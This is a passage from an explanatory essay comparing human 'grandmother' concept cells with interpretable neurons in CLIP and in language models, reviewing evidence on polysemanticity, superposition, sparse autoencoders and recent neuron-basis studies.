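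Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, found the same weakness when they tested whether people can predict a unit's behaviour. Participants saw examples of images that activated a unit strongly and weakly, then chose which of two new images activated it more. Across 767 units in nine models, they were right about 80% of the time when the examples were real photographs and the new images came from the extremes of the unit's activation range. The team also tried slightly less extreme images in two models, one of them a CLIP model, and accuracy fell sharply. CLIP's units were no easier to predict than those of GoogLeNet, a much older network. However, the study drew units from many layers, and the later layers of the CLIP models were easier to interpret. The 76% figure, which comes from a late layer, may therefore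 be accurate for strong activations but too high for the rest.

### What the OpenAI researchers claimed

Goh and colleagues rejected the term "grandmother neuron" because their neurons also respond to associated things. They worried that "concept neuron", the usual name for the human cells, would encourage people to read too much into the artificial ones. They preferred to see the artificial neurons as visual topic detectors, similar to the features that language models learn for groups of related words. OpenAI's announcement was bolder, describing a "remarkable resemblance" to the Halle Berry neuron and suggesting that abstraction may be a common mechanism of artificial and natural vision. The human recordings only weakly support that suggestion, since the cells are in a memory region and fire late for visual processing.

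The researchers reported that combinations of neurons, rather than dedicated ones, represent the vast majority of people CLIP recognises. The Trump neuron, for instance, contributes to representing Pence. Such sharing is unsurprising because the layer they studied in most detail has about 2,560 neurons, which also have to cover regions, emotions, colours, art styles and much else. Yet *Evaluating CLIP* (2021) reports that a CLIP model chose the right name from a list of 1,000 celebrities 43.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

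OpenAI's researchers could not find a neuron or an interpretable combination of neurons for some things CLIP recognises. CLIP often recognises that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but they found no San Francisco neuron and no sign that the city breaks down into parts such as "California" and "city".

Still, a few neurons can carry a lot of information. Goh and colleagues built a simple classifier for ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 object categories, using only about three CLIP neurons per category. The right category was among its top five guesses 56.4% of the time, which is poor by modern standards but far better than the 0.5% expected from guessing. Many categories share neurons. For example, a "bird" neuron counts as evidence for magpies, storks and bald eagles.

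Emotions work in a similar way. When the team traced which image neurons raise the score of the caption "I feel jealous", the main ones were a "success" neuron and a "grumpy" neuron. For "bored" they were "relaxed" and "grumpy". This is a counterexample to Roy's claim that a neuron with a clear meaning cannot belong to a population code, because the "grumpy" neuron has a clear meaning on its own but a second neuron is still needed to tell jealousy from boredom. The researchers removed some neurons from the equations by hand, so the equations are somewhat simpler than the network.

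### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The analogy is strongest in the response to writing. CLIP's image side receives a word only as pixels, so, like the patients, it has to identify a subject from the shapes of letters. *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009) reports human neurons that respond to a person's picture, written name and spoken name, whereas CLIP doesn't process sound. Goh and colleagues also found no case in which CLIP linked a word in a non-Latin script to its meaning. CLIP's response to writing can even override the rest of the picture. When they pasted the word "pizza" eight times over a photograph of a Chihuahua, the model gave "pizza" a probability of 83.7%.

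Both kinds of neuron respond to associated things, but the human ones are more selective. De Falco, Ison and colleagues (2016), in *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web*, studied 261 units that responded to more than one picture and found that the pictures tended to show related things. If a cell responded to one picture, the chance that it also responded to a closely associated one was only about 4%, compared with about 1% for a weakly associated one. The Trump neuron responds to a wide range of people, with a strength that roughly matches how closely we associate them with him.

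CLIP has a neuron for the television series *Friends* that fires for Jennifer Aniston. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe a human cell that fired for Aniston and her co-star Lisa Kudrow but not for the other cast members the patient saw. They conclude that the cell was recording something from the patient's own experience and not the category "*Friends* cast", which is much closer to what CLIP's neuron represents.

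This difference probably comes from how the two systems learn. CLIP learns its associations from captions that millions of people wrote. De Falco and colleagues measured how related pairs of pictures were using both patients' own ratings and web searches, and found that the ratings better fitted the responses of single neurons. Human cells can also learn new associations quickly, whereas CLIP's connections do not change after training, so its neurons cannot record a new event. In *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*, Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2015) showed patients a person together with an unrelated place. Within a few trials, many cells that had responded to only one of the two began responding to the other.

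The training also makes abstract features less surprising in the model than in a brain. In the course notes *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), Feucht calls the Halle Berry comparison "a little bit weird", because a model that must match pictures to captions has to represent high-level meanings somehow. Feucht adds that the human finding is contentious and that Gabriel Kreiman, one of its discoverers, now doubts this line of work. Feucht does find it surprising that some of these meanings end up in single neurons, and I also think that is the more surprising result.

 

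Goh and colleagues also had the impression that individual neurons were easier to interpret than random directions, meaning arbitrary weighted mixtures of neurons. They did not measure this, but it is the observation most relevant to whether single neurons are worth interpreting.

Some of CLIP's polysemantic neurons have no obvious counterpart among concept cells. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues call these neurons "conjoined" because the subjects overlap superficially, such as in spelling, and the neuron then responds to each subject more broadly. They suggest that the overlap could be left over from early in training, when the network could not yet tell the words apart, but they had not ruled out coincidence. The neurons that Yan and Hayden recorded during podcasts, which responded to words with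 unrelated meanings, resemble these CLIP neurons more closely than concept cells do.

The largest practical difference is that researchers can inspect and alter every neuron in CLIP. Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, argue that directly testing whether a human cell responds to just one concept appears impossible, because the patient would have to be shown an enormous number of other things. For a CLIP neuron, the same test only takes computing time. To test what an emotion neuron does, Goh and colleagues gave CLIP a blank image, raised the neuron's activation, and confirmed that the score for the matching emotion word went up. Feucht and Bau describe an experiment on a different network, a scene classifier, in which removing a single "snow" unit cut accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%. The network could still recognise ski resorts without the unit, so the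 necessity claim fails there.

The comparison may fail more thoroughly in the versions of CLIP that process images with a different design, called a transformer. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, report that many neurons there encode the same concept, so removing one reveals little because others compensate. That resembles the thousands of duplicate mother cells in Lettvin's story, except that these neurons are polysemantic. Each is selective, with a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images, but it often stands for several unrelated things, such as ships and cars. Gandelsman and colleagues used these overlaps to generate pictures that fool the model, by adding objects that share a neuron with the wrong answer.

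*Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues, 2022) tested the comparison directly against brain activity. Leila Reddy, who had worked on the 2005 recordings, was a co-author. The team used brain scans of five people looking at 50 images to check whether images that produced similar activity in the hippocampus also produced similar activity in various networks. As a group, networks trained on both pictures and language matched the hippocampus better than networks trained on only one of them. But CLIP on its own did not significantly outperform a comparable network trained only on pictures. The scans also average over many neurons, so even a clearly better match for CLIP would have shown that CLIP and the hippocampus group images in similar ways, but not whether they do so with similar neurons.

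## Readable neurons or superposition in language models

Researchers call an artificial neuron monosemantic if it is selective, meaning that it responds to only one concept. A grandmother cell in the strict sense must also be exclusive, meaning that no other neuron represents its concept. If a language model had 40 neurons that each responded only to mentions of Paris, all 40 would be monosemantic, but none would be a grandmother cell. You could conclude that the text was about Paris if one of them fired, but you could not rule Paris out if one stayed silent, because the others might be active.

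Goh and colleagues mentioned grandmother neurons when they described CLIP, but they rejected the term. Researchers who disagree about language models argue instead over polysemanticity and superposition, so the comparison with grandmother cells is other people's interpretation of their results.

### Three features in two dimensions

The activations in one part of a network form a list of numbers, which you can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. A feature is a property that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines superposition as a network giving each feature a direction in that space and having more features than dimensions.

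For example, three features can share a plane if each has an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two arrows. A feature's reading is the dot product of its arrow with the network's current arrow. For two arrows of length 1, that is the cosine of the angle between them, and the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. If only the first feature is active, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, turns them into 1, 0 and 0, the correct values.

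When the first two features are active together, their arrows add up. The reading for each is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the reading for the third is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1, so the ReLU gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The output still shows the right features, but at half strength. When all three are active, the arrows cancel and every reading is 0.

So the scheme works only if features rarely occur together. If three features are each active 1% of the time, independently of one another, then more than one is active in only about 1% of the cases where any are active. If each is active half the time, that share rises to 57%.

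Superposition can also make neurons polysemantic. If the first arrow lies along the horizontal axis and a neuron's activation is the horizontal coordinate, the activation is 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for either of the others. The neuron therefore responds to all three features, and its activation is the same for the second and third. Polysemanticity describes what a neuron responds to, and superposition is only one possible explanation for it.

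### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The most famous polysemantic neuron, in the older image model Inception v1 that Goh and colleagues compared with CLIP, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks use the same neuron for unrelated things when they have too few neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, credit Elhage and colleagues (2022), among others, with establishing this account. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an Anthropic experiment in which a small network had to represent 400 features with only 30 neurons. Such toy networks do represent more features than they have neurons, provided the features are rarely active.

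Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret than those in image models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a small one-layer model on a rubric with a maximum of 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

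Researchers therefore used sparse autoencoders to look for single-concept units elsewhere. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts the first network's activations into a much longer list of numbers, then approximately rebuilds the original activations from that list. Training favours an accurate rebuild that uses only a few entries at a time. The rebuilt activations are a weighted sum of fixed directions, one for each entry, so each direction is a candidate feature, as *Methodological disaster zone* explains. In the example of the plane, a successful autoencoder would convert two coordinates into three numbers, one for each arrow.

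This approach still looks for a localist code, but in learned features instead of neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists problems with these features. They reconstruct the model's activations imperfectly, leaving an error that nobody can interpret. One concept can split into several features, which violates exclusiveness. A specific feature can also absorb cases that a more general one should cover, so the general feature's inactivity is weak evidence that the general concept is absent.

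### The case for neurons

Current language models are transformers, which process text in short pieces called tokens. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads the stream and adds its output to it. The disputed neurons are in a part of each layer called the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Each neuron multiplies its own fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

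Arora and colleagues asked how many units a model needs for one task. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars" and measured how strongly it preferred a plural verb to a singular one. They ranked the units by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the top ones, and fixed the rest at their average activation. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve the preference almost completely, and fixing only those 200 almost completely removed it. Autoencoder features did no better.

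Earlier comparisons had favoured the autoencoders partly because researchers measured the MLP's output, after a matrix has mixed the neurons' activations. Measuring the activations before this mixing gave circuits (sets of units that account for a behaviour) about 100 times smaller. Estimating each neuron's effect more accurately removed the rest of the autoencoders' advantage.

Arora and colleagues changed the working network and not just the analysis, which Thomas and French could not do with their monkeys. The necessity claim holds for the set of 200 neurons, but the result doesn't suggest that it holds for any single neuron. A small circuit could also consist of polysemantic neurons, so sparseness alone doesn't make neurons readable. A second task gives better evidence about what neurons represent. The model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city. Small sets of neurons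 represented the intermediate step from city to state, and altering them changed the answer.

Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, often along with smaller related ones. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, so a neuron can have two unrelated jobs, one on each side, and both poles still count toward the 90%. Another 7% or so of poles have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. The claim is partly a retraction, since Cammarata co-wrote the 2020 article that introduced the standard example of superposition in an image model.

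On this view, most apparent polysemanticity comes from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to respond during training to new patterns related to those it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Goh and colleagues had suggested something similar for CLIP's conjoined neurons, which respond to subjects that share a spelling.

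Cammarata also reinterprets the cat-and-car neuron. According to Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese account of the essay, the neuron detects V shapes, including foxes' pointed faces, flames and jets of water from fireboats, while round things push its activation the other way. This is a good kind of explanation because anyone can test it on V-shaped objects that are new to the network. "Recursive generalization" is riskier as a general explanation because a determined reader can find a path between almost any two things. Cammarata's best evidence for it comes from watching neurons change during training, where the path is visible.

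A neuron can be hard to read even when a real path connects the things it responds to. The "diy" neuron's history explains why it responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself", but you can't tell from its firing which of them is in the text. Arruda and Quian Quiroga's Mr. T cell poses the same problem, since its firing could also mean Dolph Lundgren.

Leiphone also describes a direct test of superposition. Cammarata cut one layer of Inception v1, which detects curves, from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. If networks combine unrelated features in the same neurons when they run short of space, these 10 neurons should have been hard to interpret. Instead each was interpretable but broader, and a single neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. This is strong evidence about that layer. But curves appear in almost every photograph, and superposition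 is more useful when features are rare. A language model has to represent thousands of people and places that rarely come up, so superposition would help it much more than it would help a curve detector.

Tigges and colleagues, a Goodfire team that includes Cammarata, tested neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts language model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. For every token, the team set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. The model therefore predicts text almost as well without these weak activations. That would help Bowers's theory, which needs a threshold below which responses don't count.

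The team then grouped each neuron's strong activations into "modes" based on which other neurons drove the neuron and which used its output. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For instance, one neuron is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Given a description, a model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. As with AlexNet's butterfly unit, false alarms could still outnumber hits. If, hypothetically, the neuron fires in 1 passage in 100 and the error rate is the same for both kinds of passage, about five in six flagged passages will be false alarms. In a more convincing test, the team switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with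 ones predicted from the description, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage.

### The "John" neuron

Most of this evidence concerns what makes a neuron fire. In a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what each neuron adds to the residual stream. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

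Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active when the model has to name either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, so the neuron is polysemantic by the usual test. In both cases, however, it adds the word "John". An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

Plaut and McClelland objected that Bowers had no independent test of what a cell codes for. Researchers can run such a test on a language model by inspecting the vector that a neuron adds and seeing what happens when they switch the neuron off, and by that test one neuron codes for "John".

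But the "John" neuron represents a word, not a person. A grandmother cell for John the Evangelist would have to distinguish him from a piece of software that shares his name, and this neuron's output doesn't. Its closest match is a word unit in McClelland and Rumelhart's reading model. The neuron is easy to interpret as a predictor of the next word, but ambiguous as a sign of which person the text is about.

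The output test is also more lenient than it may appear. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, so its output is bound to vary less than its inputs. The 1% figure is still informative, because a single vector could have promoted several unrelated words at once, but it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons respond to only one concept.

Shone and Dunlap's results are evidence against the idea that a single neuron stores each fact. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are distributed but still readable, much as jealousy is in CLIP.

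In their second article, Shone and Dunlap tested whether readable neurons are useful for detecting harmful text. The neurons they chose generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Duplicate neurons and partial contributions would produce this pattern, because a few chosen neurons would miss what the others represent, but the neurons may also have been poorly chosen.

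### How many neurons, and how many concepts?

Goodfire's figure of 92.2% comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. In all four families of dense models (those without mixture-of-experts layers), larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number rose about twentyfold.

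| Model family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion parameters | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 |

These counts are hard to reconcile with the idea that a few grandmother cells show what a model is representing. They don't show that any neuron is polysemantic, because all 286,000 could have clear meanings. They also don't contradict the figure of 200 neurons from Arora and colleagues, who preserved one grammatical choice rather than the model's predictions in general. Part of the rise may also come from the way the counts were measured. Larger models usually start with a lower loss, so an allowance of 2.9% is smaller in absolute terms.

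The group raises a more specific doubt about the Goodfire result. Tigges and colleagues left untouched one expert that processes every token. If that expert is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. Routers may also make neurons look more selective than they are, since an expert's neurons process only the tokens the router sends them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective as routing did. The group has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

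Cammarata's 90% estimate is harder to check because it depends on what counts as one concept. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that this choice can decide whether a neuron is labelled "monosemantic" or "polysemantic", and Cammarata warns against relying on the exact number. The estimate also depends on the threshold below which researchers ignore activations. As in Roy's defence of grandmother cells, almost any neuron represents only one concept if concepts can be broad enough.

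Predicting a neuron's activations is a better test of whether it is readable than giving it a label, and the evidence from such predictions is mixed. *NeuronScope* (2026) treats many neurons as responding to several distinct patterns and describes each pattern separately. In three open language models, these descriptions matched the neurons' real activations better than descriptions written in a single pass. This suggests that one short label often leaves something out, but the method also revises its descriptions repeatedly, which could account for some of the improvement.

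The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents Goodfire's results rest on and proposes repeating the tests on gibberish, jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards) and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. The recordings in epilepsy patients were similarly limited, because the patients saw mostly familiar things. This limitation is more serious for language models, because people want to interpret them partly to anticipate behaviour that ordinary text doesn't bring out.

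### Superposition in the stream

Language models may have both readable neurons and superposition, but in different parts of the model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Linsefors reasons that the residual stream needs much more compression because every layer has to write to it. Superposition everywhere would also create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Linsefors adds that a Goodfire method for breaking a model's weights into working parts finds fewer parts in the MLPs than there are neurons, whereas we would expect more if the neurons were in superposition.

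The three arrows show how this could work. Suppose the plane is the residual stream, and three neurons each read one arrow and apply a ReLU. The stream is in superposition because it holds three features in two dimensions. Yet when a single feature is active, only its neuron fires, so each neuron is monosemantic.

Not everyone accepts that each neuron represents a single feature. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), an Anthropic study from August, starts from the view that each neuron contributes to several features depending on the context. It also describes a problem that would remain even if every neuron represented only one. Because units communicate through a crowded residual stream, the model's weights can appear to connect two units strongly even though the two are never active together on real text. Someone who knew what every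 neuron represented would still have to work out which connections the model actually uses.
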